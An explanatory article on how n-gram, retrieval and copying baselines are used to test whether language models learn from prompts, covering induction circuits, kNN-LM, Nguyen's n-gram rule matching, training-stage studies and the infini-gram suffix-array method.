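# N-gram and retrieval baselines as tests of in-context learning and generalisation in language models

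## N-gram models, retrieval and copying as baselines

N-gram and retrieval baselines are simple prediction procedures that researchers compare with large language models. An n-gram model counts which words follow which in a body of text and predicts the next word from those counts. A retrieval baseline finds an earlier case that resembles the present one and repeats what came after it. When a language model's output matches that of a baseline, the output alone is weak evidence that the model did anything more sophisticated.

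Researchers need the comparison because a model can reach a correct answer in more than one way. Suppose a prompt lists several place names with the number of vowels in each and ends with a new name. A model that gives the right number may have worked out the task and counted, recalled the answer from its training text, or copied a number from one of the examples and happened to be right. *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (2024) uses vowel counting because the task tends to bring out copying. Given Florida, which has three vowels, a model that copies outputs a 2 or a 1 from its examples. Copying the 2 would have given the correct answer for Texas, which has two vowels.

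### Tokens, transformers and attention

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that came next in the training text gets a higher probability. After training, the weights normally stay fixed and only the prompt changes between uses.

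Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text and revises these vectors layer by layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes attention heads, the components most relevant here, as moving information. At each position, a head assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, reads from each in proportion to its weight, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. Each layer runs several heads in parallel, and heads in later layers can use what heads in earlier layers have added.

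### Predicting by counting

An n-gram is a run of n tokens. An n-gram model estimates the next token from how often each token followed the same n−1 tokens in some body of text. The idea is older than the computer: in 1913 the mathematician Andrei Markov used it to predict whether the next letter of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* would be a vowel or a consonant. With c for the last n−1 tokens and w for a candidate next token, the estimate is a ratio of two counts:

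P(w | c) = count(c followed by w) / count(c)

*N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2025), estimates next-word probabilities from counts in 9,332 sentences that people typed or spoke to a restaurant-information system. The word "want" occurs 927 times, and "to" follows it 608 times, so P(to | want) is 608/927, or about 0.66. This is a bigram model (n = 2) because it conditions on one preceding token. A unigram model (n = 1) ignores context and gives each token a probability equal to its share of the whole text, while a trigram model (n = 3) conditions on two preceding tokens.

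A larger n makes the context more specific but also much rarer. Jurafsky and Martin remark that even the entire web is too small to give good counts for whole sentences, because people keep writing new ones. The usual remedy is backoff, which drops the earliest token of the context and counts again, repeating until there is a match. Versions differ in how they define a match. The textbook version shortens the context whenever the context plus the candidate token has a count of zero. Different candidates can then end up with contexts of different lengths, so their probabilities no longer add up to one without a correction. The ∞-gram model in *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from the longest possible context and shortens it only until the context itself appears in the counted text. One can also take a weighted average of the estimates for several values of n (interpolation)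 or move some probability to continuations with a count of zero (smoothing).

Transformers can also represent n-gram statistics. A transformer with no layers predicts each token from the current token alone, and Elhage and colleagues point out that the best it can do is approximate the bigram statistics of its training text, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Every larger transformer also has this direct path from current token to prediction. One layer of attention adds associations across a gap, such as "mind" after "keep … in".

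### Counts from the corpus and counts from the prompt

The term "n-gram model" covers two baselines that take their counts from different text. A corpus n-gram model uses counts from the training corpus, so it captures what is usual in the language. An in-context n-gram model applies the same formula to the current prompt alone, with no counts carried over from earlier prompts. For example, in a short story whose hero is called Barack Levin, the corpus model still gives "Obama" as the most likely token after "Barack", while the in-context model gives "Levin" from the name's second appearance onwards.

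Take a prompt of seven tokens, A B A C A B A. The last token is A. There are three earlier As, and the tokens after them are B, C and B, so the in-context bigram model gives B a probability of 2/3 and C a probability of 1/3. Other values of n give other answers:

| In-context predictor | What it counts | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | every token in the prompt | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 |
| Bigram | tokens after an earlier A | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
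| Trigram | tokens after an earlier B A | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Three counting rules predict three different next tokens for the same seven-token prompt, A B A C A B A. Backoff from a long context predicts C, because the last four tokens, C A B A, never appear earlier, but the last three, A B A, appear once, followed by C. A corpus bigram may predict a fourth token, say D, if D usually follows A in the training text, whatever else the prompt contains.

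Researchers often measure how far apart two predictors are with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give each token. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The unigram and bigram rows above differ by 4/7, 8/21 and 4/21, so the distance between them is 4/7, or about 0.57. Agreement, a coarser measure, is the share of positions at which two predictors have the same top token. It ignores how much probability each predictor gives that token, so two predictors that give it 0.51 and 0.99 agree at that position even though the total variation distance between them is at least 0.48.

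The term "in-context learning" is broad enough to include what an in-context n-gram model does by counting. It means a change in a model's predictions caused by examples or patterns in the prompt, with the weights unchanged. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) separates two ways of studying it. In few-shot work, the prompt holds several solved instances of a task, and the experimenter scores the answer to a new one. The other approach measures how much better a model predicts tokens late in an ordinary text than tokens early in it; the paper compares the 500th token with the 50th. An in-context n-gram model can do in-context learning by the second measure, because its counts improve as the text goes on, and on some tasks it can also do so by the first.

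### The induction circuit

Attention heads can do in-context counting themselves. Elhage and colleagues found an arrangement of heads that does this when they analysed small transformers, and they named it the induction head. "Induction circuit" is the clearer term, because the arrangement needs two heads in different layers.

The earlier head of the pair, a previous-token head, copies into each position the identity of the token just before it. In A B A C A B A, this marks the positions that hold B, C and the second B as coming after A. At the final A, the later head, the matching head, attends to the marked positions and raises the probability of the tokens there. If it spreads its attention evenly over the three positions, two hold B and one holds C, so its output is 2/3 B and 1/3 C, exactly as in the in-context bigram model. A single layer cannot do this, because the matching head depends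 on marks written by a head in an earlier layer.

Nothing in the circuit is a stored table of pairs. Olsson and colleagues test for it with repeated sequences of random tokens, on which the rule "A was followed by B, so B will follow A again" works whatever A and B are. The circuit can therefore complete a pair that never occurs in the training corpus, and a poor fit between a model and corpus counts is no evidence at all against copying from the prompt. (Olsson and colleagues go further and argue that circuits of this kind may produce most in-context learning in large models, a claim with much stronger support in small models than in large ones.)

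Attention that falls only on exact matches is an idealisation. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) worked out what a two-layer circuit computes when attention is softer. For a one-token context and no special start-of-text token, their formula gives each earlier position a weight of e^β if the token before it matches the current token and 1 if it does not. Each candidate's probability is its share of the total weight. In the seven-token prompt, B's probability is 2e^β / (3e^β + 3). A very large β gives the bigram answer of 2/3. With β = 0, matches make no difference and the result is nearly the unigram count, except that the first token drops out because nothing precedes it. At β = 3, the probabilities are about 0.64 for B, 0.32 for C and 0.05 for A. A real induction circuit's predictions may therefore fall between two rows of the table, and a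 researcher who compares a model only with raw counts could mistake softened counting for a more complex mechanism.

Circuits can also match longer contexts. In a small transformer studied in *In-Context Language Learning* (2024), two previous-token heads in successive layers feed a later head that attends to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the prompt's last two tokens (the trigram row of the table). Longer matches may matter more than single-token ones in ordinary text. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) finds that one-token matching accounts for under two percent of the attention in a 7-billion-parameter model reading prose, and that the heads it identifies respond more strongly to two-token matches, some by a factor of ten. The paper measures attention without disabling any heads, so it doesn't show how much the model's predictions depend on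 that attention.

### Nearest neighbours and copied answers

A retrieval baseline is any predictor that finds a stored or prompted item and returns what was paired with it. The match can be approximate, whereas an n-gram model requires an exact one. For example, "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote" share only one word, but much the same words can follow either. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to motivate nearest-neighbour retrieval.

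Their method runs a trained language model over a text collection once. At every position, it stores the vector that the model computes for the context so far, together with the token that came next. To predict a new token, it computes the vector for the new context and finds the k closest stored vectors (k = 1,024 in their experiments). Each of these neighbours adds probability to the token stored with it, by an amount that decreases exponentially with distance. The final prediction is a weighted average of the resulting distribution and the language model's own prediction.

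On a Wikipedia benchmark, this lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 18.65 to 16.12. Mixing in an ordinary n-gram model lowered it by only about 0.2 points. A cache that retrieved from earlier in the same test document lowered it to 18.27. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that the cache helped so little because transformers can already copy recent words through attention.

Such a procedure is hard to treat as the "simple" side of a comparison, because its vectors come from a trained neural network that has already learned which contexts are alike. Judging similarity is the hard part, so if a large model's predictions matched this baseline, it would be odd to conclude that prediction is mere lookup.

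Retrieval within a prompt is the copying heuristic, a rule that reuses an output already in the prompt, usually from the most similar example. *Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) measured how strongly two models follow it when labelling product reviews as positive or negative. The examples in the prompt included an exact duplicate of the test review, with either the right or the wrong label. When the label was wrong, GPT-J (6 billion weights) repeated it 73.9% of the time and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) 81.7%. With ordinary correctly labelled examples, GPT-J classified about 84% of these reviews correctly, so if it had ignored the duplicate, it would have given the wrong label for about one review in six. When the duplicate's label was right, GPT-J gave that label 90.8% of the time and GPT-NeoX 94.2%, but this is weak evidence of copying because a model that simply read the review well would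 also have given the right label.

### Using the context, learning a rule, composing something new

A baseline is evidence only against a particular claim, and people make at least three claims about what a model does with a prompt. The most modest is that the model uses its context, so different examples would have led to different output. The baselines for this claim are predictors that ignore the examples, such as a corpus n-gram model whose context is too short to reach them. A common test is to shuffle the examples' labels. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, argues that if accuracy is the same with shuffled labels, the model ignored the content of the examples and relied on prior knowledge.

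A model can use its context without learning a rule from it. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reports that models kept up to 95% of the benefit of worked examples when the prompt supplied only the inputs or only the set of possible labels, in the right format. The models used the examples to identify the kind of text to expect and the allowed answers. They had already learned the link between input and label in training, for instance that "wonderful" goes with a positive review. The paper counts using examples this way as learning in a broad sense. In its strict sense, learning means picking up the link between input and label from the prompt.

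Learning a rule from the context is a stronger claim than its rival explanations, in-context n-grams and the copying heuristic. Experimenters replace the labels with arbitrary ones so that the model can't rely on what it learned in training. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* argues that only a model that learns the mapping in the prompt can then beat chance. But if similar images tend to share a class, a model can also beat chance by finding the most similar example and repeating its label, so the argument holds only if this counts as learning the mapping. Whether it should count is partly a matter of definition. *Contrast Matters* (2026) scores in-context learning by how closely a prediction follows the labels of the examples, weighted by their similarity to the test item, and uses "copying" only for output that follows a label regardless of similarity.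 The same behaviour can therefore be recorded as successful in-context learning in one study and as a copying heuristic in another.

The most demanding claim is that the model produces novel compositions, meaning correct outputs that combine known parts in ways not given in the training data or the prompt. Linguistic tests often move a word to a new position. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) uses a benchmark in which "hedgehog" appears in the training set only as the subject of a sentence, and the model must then handle it in another role.

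Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed a prompt version of this test in *From Copying to Composition*. Each prompt defines made-up endings for four words: small takes *-il*, big takes *-or*, one takes *-um* and many takes *-nak*. The prompt then shows three of the four combinations of size and number on nonsense stems, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and the model must complete the fourth, "big many wug". A model that applies the definitions will answer *wug-or-nak*, while one that copies the ending pattern of the closest example will answer *wug-or-um*.

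Rival explanations for a model's success include retrieval from the training corpus, which is harder to rule out than copying from the prompt because anyone can read the prompt. Yang and colleagues draw new words, endings and pairings for every prompt, so memorised word-and-ending pairs do not help. Other studies search training corpora for the test material. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), which uses invented languages, searched eight large training corpora for 19 strings from its prompts and answers and found one, in unrelated contexts. The paper includes the caveat that such searches cannot prove that the material was absent from a model's training data.

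### When a baseline works as a control

A baseline's failure counts in the model's favour only if the baseline had the same information as the model. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to label film reviews as positive or negative after showing it the three most similar labelled sentences from another dataset. Their baseline was a vote among the labels of the nearest sentences, with no language model to interpret them. They measured similarity with an encoder, a separate network that turns a sentence into a vector. With a general-purpose encoder, the vote scored 50.20%, about chance, and GPT-3 scored 91.99%. But when the encoder had been trained on sentiment labels, the vote scored 92.46% and GPT-3 scored 93.43%.

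The margin fell from about 42 points to one because the baseline's measure of similarity changed. A general-purpose encoder may place two reviews close together because both discuss war films, and then the vote has no useful information about sentiment, whereas GPT-3 had already learned to recognise praise and complaint in training. Liu and colleagues took both comparisons as signs that GPT-3 was critical to the result. The comparison with the better encoder is only weak evidence for that, especially since the vote beat the 87.95% that GPT-3 averaged with randomly chosen examples. The similar scores don't show that GPT-3 was voting, however, because two procedures can score about the same while getting different reviews wrong.

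Comparisons with n-gram models need the same caution. A corpus 5-gram model conditions on four tokens, while the transformer it is compared with may condition on thousands. If the transformer predicts better, the longer context could be the only reason. An in-context bigram model estimates its probabilities only from the prompt, so it predicts English text less well than a model trained on English.

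A control also needs a test on which the model's supposed method and the baseline can give different answers. On the prompt A B A B A, the in-context bigram, the in-context trigram, the induction circuit and the rule "the letters alternate" all give B, so an output of B is almost no evidence of which method the model uses. The prompt A B A C A B A is a better test, because reading it as a repeated block A B A C gives C, while the in-context bigram gives B as the most likely next token. The in-context trigram also gives C, however, so an answer of C rules out simple one-token copying but not copying after a two-token match.

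## Matching a transformer's predictions with short n-gram rules

A researcher can check, token by token, how closely corpus n-grams reproduce a model's predictions on ordinary text, even though such text isn't designed to separate two methods as prompts like A B A C A B A are. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, did this for transformers he had trained himself. In his best results, a short n-gram rule has the same top token as the model at 79% of positions in children's stories and 68% in Wikipedia articles. However, he chose the rule separately for each position by looking at the model's prediction there.

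### Keeping, dropping and replacing tokens

Nguyen's rules can match context more loosely than a plain n-gram model, which requires exact matches. For each of the last seven tokens, a rule keeps the token, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any single token. As in a plain n-gram model, the probability of a next token is the number of times it follows the resulting pattern in the training corpus, divided by the number of times any token follows that pattern.

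The three operations loosely imitate attention, which can use a token, ignore it, or respond in the same way to several interchangeable words.

Take the context "the tired dog", and suppose for illustration that the training corpus consists of five sentences: "the tired dog slept", "the brown dog barked", "the old dog barked", "the dog ran" and "the dog ran home". Three of the possible rules differ only in what they do with "tired":

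| Pattern | Treatment of "tired" | Matches | slept | barked | ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the tired dog | keep | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| the dog | drop | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| the * dog | wildcard | 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

Nguyen then selects the rule whose distribution has the smallest total variation distance from the model's. If the model gives "barked" 0.5, "slept" 0.4 and "ran" 0.1, the distances are 0.6 for the first rule, 0.9 for the second and about 0.17 for the third, the wildcard rule. He would select the wildcard rule, and the position would count as an agreement because the rule and the model have the same top token.

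Nguyen counts 378 distinct rules for seven tokens of context, which looks like a slip. His totals for one to six tokens are 2, 5, 13, 34, 89 and 233, and the same way of counting gives 610 for seven.

### How often the closest rule agrees

The main experiment trains a transformer with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 generated. The training set has about 480 million tokens, few enough to count every n-gram of the lengths Nguyen needed. He compared the model's predictions with those of the rules on 100 held-out stories, about 22,000 tokens.

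He tried several sets of rules. The suffix rules keep every token from some point onwards, so they are ordinary n-gram models of different lengths. A larger set also allows rules that drop tokens, and the full set allows wildcards as well. For comparison, he included a single backoff rule, which works like the ∞-gram model but limits the context length. The table gives the percentage agreement with the model's predictions for each, and the average total variation distance from them.

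| Rules | Who or what picks the rule | 1 token | 4 tokens | 7 tokens | Distance at 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backoff | fixed in advance | 30.0 | 52.7 | 56.7 | 0.466 |
| Suffix | closest to the model | 30.0 | 57.9 | 65.6 | 0.381 |
| Keep or drop | closest to the model | 30.0 | 60.0 | 71.1 | 0.335 |
| Full set | closest to the model | 30.0 | 62.4 | 78.0 | 0.274 |

The headline figure of 79% comes from the same model, stories and rules. Nguyen changed only how he selected the closest rule, replacing total variation distance with L∞ distance, which is the largest difference in probability for any one token. A rule can therefore score well if it gets the likeliest tokens roughly right, whatever it does with thousands of unlikely ones. This probably explains why the top tokens match slightly more often, at 78.9% of positions, although agreement for the suffix rules falls from 65.6%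 to 65.2%. Nguyen also points out that two distributions that spread their probability thinly can be close in L∞ distance while favouring quite different tokens.

The Wikipedia figure also uses L∞ distance. It comes from a model with 1.4 billion weights, a training set of 4.4 billion tokens and ten held-out passages of 2,048 tokens each. The full set of rules agrees with this model at 67.7% of positions, or 65.0% if total variation distance is used to select the rule. The fixed backoff rule agrees at 43.9%.

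### Choosing the rule after seeing the answer

Nguyen calls the 78% "perhaps a remarkably high figure", given that the TinyStories model's top token matches the true next token at only 69.6% of positions. But the two percentages aren't comparable, because the model has to predict an unseen token, whereas Nguyen selects the rule after seeing the model's prediction.

In the dog example, each of the three rules ranks a different verb highest, so the model scores an agreement whichever verb it ranks highest. If the model had instead given "slept" a probability of 0.8 and the other two verbs 0.1 each, the closest rule would have been the one that keeps all three words, which also ranks "slept" highest. If it had given "ran" 0.8, the closest rule would have been the one that drops "tired", which also ranks "ran" highest.

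Selecting a rule after the fact can greatly increase agreement with the model, even if no individual rule predicts it well. Suppose that five rules each agree with a model at 30% of positions, the bigram rule's rate on TinyStories, and that their successes are independent. All five miss at 0.7⁵ of positions, or about 17%, so at least one agrees at the other 83%, although none of them has become a better predictor. This is an illustration, not an estimate for Nguyen's rules, which tend to succeed and fail together because their patterns share tokens. For example, every match for "the tired dog" is also a match for "the * dog". Nguyen also selects the rule with the closest distribution to the model's, which may have the wrong top token even when another rule has the right one.

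The backoff and suffix rows of the table measure the effect more directly. Both use the same eight n-gram models, from the unigram to the 8-gram. Choosing the model closest to the transformer's prediction, rather than always taking the longest match, raises agreement by about nine points. Some of this gain may reflect what the transformer does. For instance, it may give little weight to a long match that occurs only once and rely on a shorter one, which the backoff rule can't do. The rest comes from choosing the model after seeing the transformer's prediction, and the experiment can't separate the two. On Wikipedia, the backoff rule reaches 43.9% agreement with either four or seven tokens of context. Over the same range, agreement for the full set of rules rises from 54.4% to 65.0% when total variation distance is used to select the rule.

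In an extreme version of the problem that Nguyen discusses, a set with one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each giving its token a probability of 1, would agree with any model at 100% of positions. He replies that such rules would be far from the model's distribution wherever several tokens are plausible. By contrast, he reports that the average distance for his full set falls from 0.738 with one token of context to 0.274 with seven. That fall is weak evidence, because each larger set contains the smaller ones and adding rules can't increase the smallest distance.

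The final distance is better evidence, though the margin is modest. The closest all-or-nothing rule is the one that predicts the model's top token, and its distance is 1 minus the probability the model gives that token. A version of the 160-million-weight model trained for a single pass through the stories predicts the correct token at 63.2% of positions. If its confidence matches its accuracy, the closest all-or-nothing rules would be about 0.37 from its predictions on average, against 0.275 for Nguyen's full set. Some of his selected rules are also all-or-nothing. In the passages he prints, a few are based on a single match in the training corpus, so they give the token that followed that match a probability of 1.

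The paper does not test how often the rules match other targets. For each position, Nguyen could have selected the rule closest to the true next token, to the predictions of a different kind of model, or to the transformer's own prediction at some unrelated position. The 78% would be evidence about this transformer if the rules matched those targets much less often, but would mostly reflect how flexible the rule set is if they matched almost as often. He does track how well the selected rules predict the true text, but this doesn't provide the missing comparison because he selects them for their closeness to the model.

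In a side experiment that comes closer to a control, Nguyen trained a second transformer that could see only one token of context, so it could learn only bigram statistics. When both models receive a single token, its predictions are much closer to the bigram counts than the ordinary transformer's are. Reference points like this make a distance easier to interpret. *In-Context Language Learning*, for example, reports a transformer's average distance from an in-context trigram model (0.21) alongside its distance from the true source of the text (0.36).

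As TinyStories models grow from 160 million to 420 million to 1.4 billion weights, their agreement with the full rule set barely changes (77.9%, 77.9% and 78.2%), while accuracy on the true text rises from 63.2% to 66.9%. This pattern would appear if the rule set were flexible enough to follow almost any sensible predictor. It would also appear if larger models relied on the same counts and combined them better, so the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

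### Describing a prediction and explaining it

Nguyen says his paper describes the transformer's predictions rather than explaining them, and he does not claim that the transformer uses his rules. He distinguishes the form of a prediction, which is the function of training counts it resembles, from the selection of that function over others. A description gives only the form, one prediction at a time and after the fact. An explanation would also give the reasons for the selection, so that one could say in advance which rule will fit and when.

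The distinction matters because choosing the right rule may be the hard part of prediction. Replacing "tired" with "brown" in "the tired dog" should leave the likely continuation much the same, but the same replacement for "hot" in "the hot dog" would change it. Knowing which words are interchangeable takes some knowledge of English, and a model with that knowledge would seem to follow the wildcard rule in the first case and the exact rule in the second. A model whose predictions closely fit simple rules may therefore still have a sophisticated way of choosing among them.

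Agreement with a corpus n-gram doesn't show that the model relied on the corpus if the prompt alone would have been enough to produce the prediction. One of Nguyen's test stories introduces a rhinoceros named Roxy, a name that his tokenizer splits into "R" and "oxy", and the next sentence begins with "R". The model predicts "oxy", and so does the closest suffix rule, because the sequence "oxy", full stop, "R" occurs eight times in the training corpus. But an induction circuit would also predict "oxy" by copying the name from the previous sentence. Nguyen notes that training statistics leave out in-context learning.

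A step towards explaining a transformer's predictions would be to derive rules from its components instead of its output. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) derives rules such as "Vancouver … speaks → English" from the way attention heads combine tokens, then tests how well they predict when a feature inside the model becomes active. Because these rules come from the model's workings, they can fail on new text, which a rule selected to fit each answer hardly can. But they are incomplete for most transformers because they ignore the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately between rounds of attention.

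### From short to long n-grams during training

Changes during training are better evidence than a single agreement figure. The same rules are available at every stage, so the size of the rule set can't by itself explain why different rules fit at different times. Nguyen found that the TinyStories model's predictions first move closer to all of his rule sets, then move away from rules with up to four tokens of context while still approaching those with six or seven. He compares this to a curriculum in which easier rules give way to more complex ones.

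Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, found the same order without selecting any rules. They trained five models with 124 million weights each and, at many points in training, recorded the probability each model gave to each of a million tokens of unseen text. The predictions were most similar to a unigram model after about 1,000 training steps, and then to 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models in turn. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the text the models generated consisted of "the", commas and full stops. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first". By 10,000 steps, most completions were coherent sentences.

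The five runs were most alike when they resembled a unigram model. They drifted slightly apart until about when they came closest to a 5-gram model, then grew more alike again. Short n-grams are unlikely to explain this second convergence, because it happened as the models moved past their closest fit to all five n-gram models.

Nguyen also trained the same model five times on the same stories in different orders and measured how much the runs' predictions differed, to find out which predictions his rules fit best. On about 6,000 seven-token contexts, the predictions that varied little between runs tended to be close to those of one of the suffix rules, even where the context was rare in the training corpus. The frequency of the context was a poorer guide to how well the rules fit. Among contexts that occurred only once, some predictions nearly matched the counts for the full context and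 others had almost no overlap with them.

This finding is partly arithmetic, because one fixed rule can't be close to five predictions that are far from one another. If the runs differ by 0.4 on average, any rule must differ from them by at least 0.2 on average. Stable predictions usually do have a rule nearby, which arithmetic doesn't guarantee, but this may simply be because they occur where the text is easy to predict. After "once upon a", for example, every run will give "time" a high probability, and so will most n-gram models.

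Training a transformer for too long worsens its predictions from short contexts. Nguyen trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters for ten passes through TinyStories, until it began to do worse on new stories while still improving on the training set. As the model overfit, its errors on both sets also increased when it was given only the last few tokens of each context. He suggests that the model was memorising long contexts at the expense of statistics for shorter ones. If so, one could detect this kind of overfitting from the training set alone, by tracking errors on short contexts.

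### Correlations across architectures

In the largest study of these stages, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined 1,418 copies of models saved at different points in training. They did not select rules. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion weights. Most were transformers, but some used Mamba or RWKV, two designs without a transformer's attention heads.

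The researchers tested the models on 77,999 words from sentences absent from the models' training corpora. For each word, they recorded the log-probability under each language model and under 1- to 5-gram models. They used the infini-gram search engine to get the n-gram counts from each language model's own training corpus. They then correlated the language model's log-probabilities with those of each n-gram model.

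In all the models, the correlation peaked first for unigrams and then for longer n-grams in order. Larger models later moved further away from the short n-grams than smaller ones did. The researchers also trained small Pythia (a transformer design), Mamba and RWKV models on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of any two of these models at the same step had a correlation of at least 0.93. The n-gram stages therefore need no explanation specific to attention, and the researchers suggest that the task of predicting the next token may itself produce them. (Experiments on artificial sequences from a known source test this idea under tighter control.)

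Michaelov and colleagues next estimated the model's log-probability for each word by combining the word's unigram log-probability, its 5-gram log-probability and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. At the unigram peak, this formula accounts for between 86% and 98% of the variance in the model's values, depending on the model. The fit then drops, but after the first steps of training it stays at 50% or more, even for the largest models. The formula fits almost as well on words not used to fit it. Late in training, the models still give common words a higher probability than the 5-gram value alone would predict.

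In this design, each model copy gets one formula with fixed weights for all words, so the formula can't be chosen or adjusted afterwards to fit the model's answer on a particular word. The high figures still need careful reading, because the 98% includes the contribution of meaning and comes from an early stage when a model has learned little beyond word frequency.

A correlation is also less informative about individual predictions than agreement is. It uses only the probability of the word that occurred, so a language model and an n-gram model can correlate well and still give the highest probability to different words. The probabilities don't have to be close either. Suppose an n-gram model gives three words probabilities of 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.25, and a language model gives them 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. The log-probabilities correlate perfectly because each of the language model's is half the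 n-gram model's, yet the language model gives the first word 100 times the probability that the n-gram model does.

Anything that responds to how predictable words are, including people, will correlate with n-gram probabilities to some degree. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) finds that the time readers spend on a word correlates with its n-gram probability, more strongly for unigrams and bigrams than for longer n-grams, but this does not show that readers consult a table of word pairs.

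The n-gram models also overlap with one another, because a word that is common in general tends to be common after a given phrase. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) measured how much this matters inside Pythia-1B, a transformer with a billion weights. It used linear probes, simple formulas fitted to read a quantity from the model's internal vectors. The probes accounted for 89% of the variance in unigram log-probabilities, 82% for bigrams and 76% for trigrams. But when the target was only what the trigram adds to the bigram, the figure fell to 18%. Most of the apparent match with trigrams was a match with shorter n-grams. (A probe can show that a quantity is available inside a model, but not that the model uses it.)

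The choice of corpus may also affect the results. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) took its 5-gram scores from Wikipedia, not from the models' training corpus. The correlation between these scores and the models' predictions was 0.57 for a Pythia model with 70 million weights and 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion. Michaelov and colleagues counted n-grams in the training corpus and found instead that 5-grams account for more of the behaviour of larger models than of smaller ones. One possible reason for the difference is that Wikipedia lacks many of the longer sequences, so 5-gram scores based on it often back off to shorter n-grams, from which larger models' predictions diverge.

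For the largest Pythia models, the three-part formula loses the most accuracy late in training, when these models already do better than the smaller ones on standard language tests. Michaelov and colleagues infer that the largest models' predictions probably reflect more complex cues by then.

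## Looking up the longest match in the training corpus

The n-gram models in these comparisons use at most seven tokens of context. A language model's prediction that differs from all of theirs could still come from a longer passage in the training corpus, such as a licence notice or a famous quotation. The ∞-gram model covers this case because it uses the longest ending of the prompt that occurs in the corpus. The effective n of a prediction is one plus the length of that ending, so an effective n of 5 means four preceding tokens matched.

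### Finding the match

A table of counts for every length of n-gram would be hopelessly large. In *Infini-gram*, Liu and colleagues put the size of a table for 5-grams alone at 28 terabytes for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. They use a suffix array instead, which is a list of every position in the corpus, in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Their illustration is a six-letter string, a a b a c a:

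| Row | Starting position | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | a |
| 2 | 1 | a a b a c a |
| 3 | 2 | a b a c a |
| 4 | 4 | a c a |
| 5 | 3 | b a c a |
| 6 | 5 | c a |

All occurrences of a sequence are adjacent in this order, so counting them only requires finding the first and last rows that begin with the sequence. For "a" these are rows 1 and 4, so the count is four. For "b a" they are both row 5, so the count is one.

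For the prompt c b a, no row begins with "c b a", but row 5 begins with "b a", so the ∞-gram model uses those two letters as its context. Its effective n is 3, and it predicts c with a probability of 1 because c is the only letter that follows "b a" in the string. Liu and colleagues call such a prediction sparse. A bigram model would use only the final "a" and give a, b and c a probability of 1/3 each, because each follows "a" once.

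A program finds the two rows by binary search. It looks at the middle row, discards the half of the list that can't contain the target, and repeats. About 39 halvings are enough for 360 billion tokens. A count takes around 20 milliseconds, even for a sequence of 1,000 tokens. The index needs seven bytes of disk space per token, two for the token and five for the position.

### Predicting human text

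Liu and colleagues tested the ∞-gram model on the Pile, a public training corpus that mixes web pages, books, code, patents, emails and other kinds of text. They took counts from its 360-billion-token training set and predicted tokens in its validation set, using the first 1,024 tokens of 50 documents from each kind of source. The ∞-gram model agreed with the human text at 47% of tokens, and a 5-gram model with counts from the same corpus agreed at 29%. Unlike Nguyen's 79%, each figure is for a single rule fixed in advance and measures agreement with the text rather than with a transformer's predictions.

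Liu and colleagues counted agreement when the true next token got more than half the probability, because looking up one token's probability is faster than finding the top token. If three continuations have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and the text has the first, they count a miss even though the top token was right. They report that the difference from ordinary accuracy is small.

Agreement rises with the length of the match, exceeding 75% where the effective n is at least 16. It is also 75% for sparse predictions, which cover more than half of all tokens. Because overall agreement is 47%, the remaining predictions must agree with the text at less than 20% of tokens. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, which requires the actual token to get more than half of the probability. This is less likely when several tokens share it. The number of times the matched ending occurs in the corpus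 made little difference to agreement.

Long matches occur mostly where a text repeats something, and repeated text is easy to predict by any method, so these figures should not be read as the effect of lengthening the context. The ∞-gram model does well on the later parts of long words such as "hippopotamus" and on names that have already begun, such as "Trinity College" after "educated at Tr". It does poorly on the first token of a name, where the right choice depends on facts that may be stated much earlier in the text or not at all.

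### How much real text a lookup covers

Over 90% of the tokens in Liu and colleagues' test had an effective n of at least 5, although even their largest index can contain only a tiny fraction of the possible five-token strings. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, such strings. The index combines several corpora into 5 trillion tokens, and at most one five-token string starts at each position, so it can hold no more than about 2 in every 100 billion of the possible strings.

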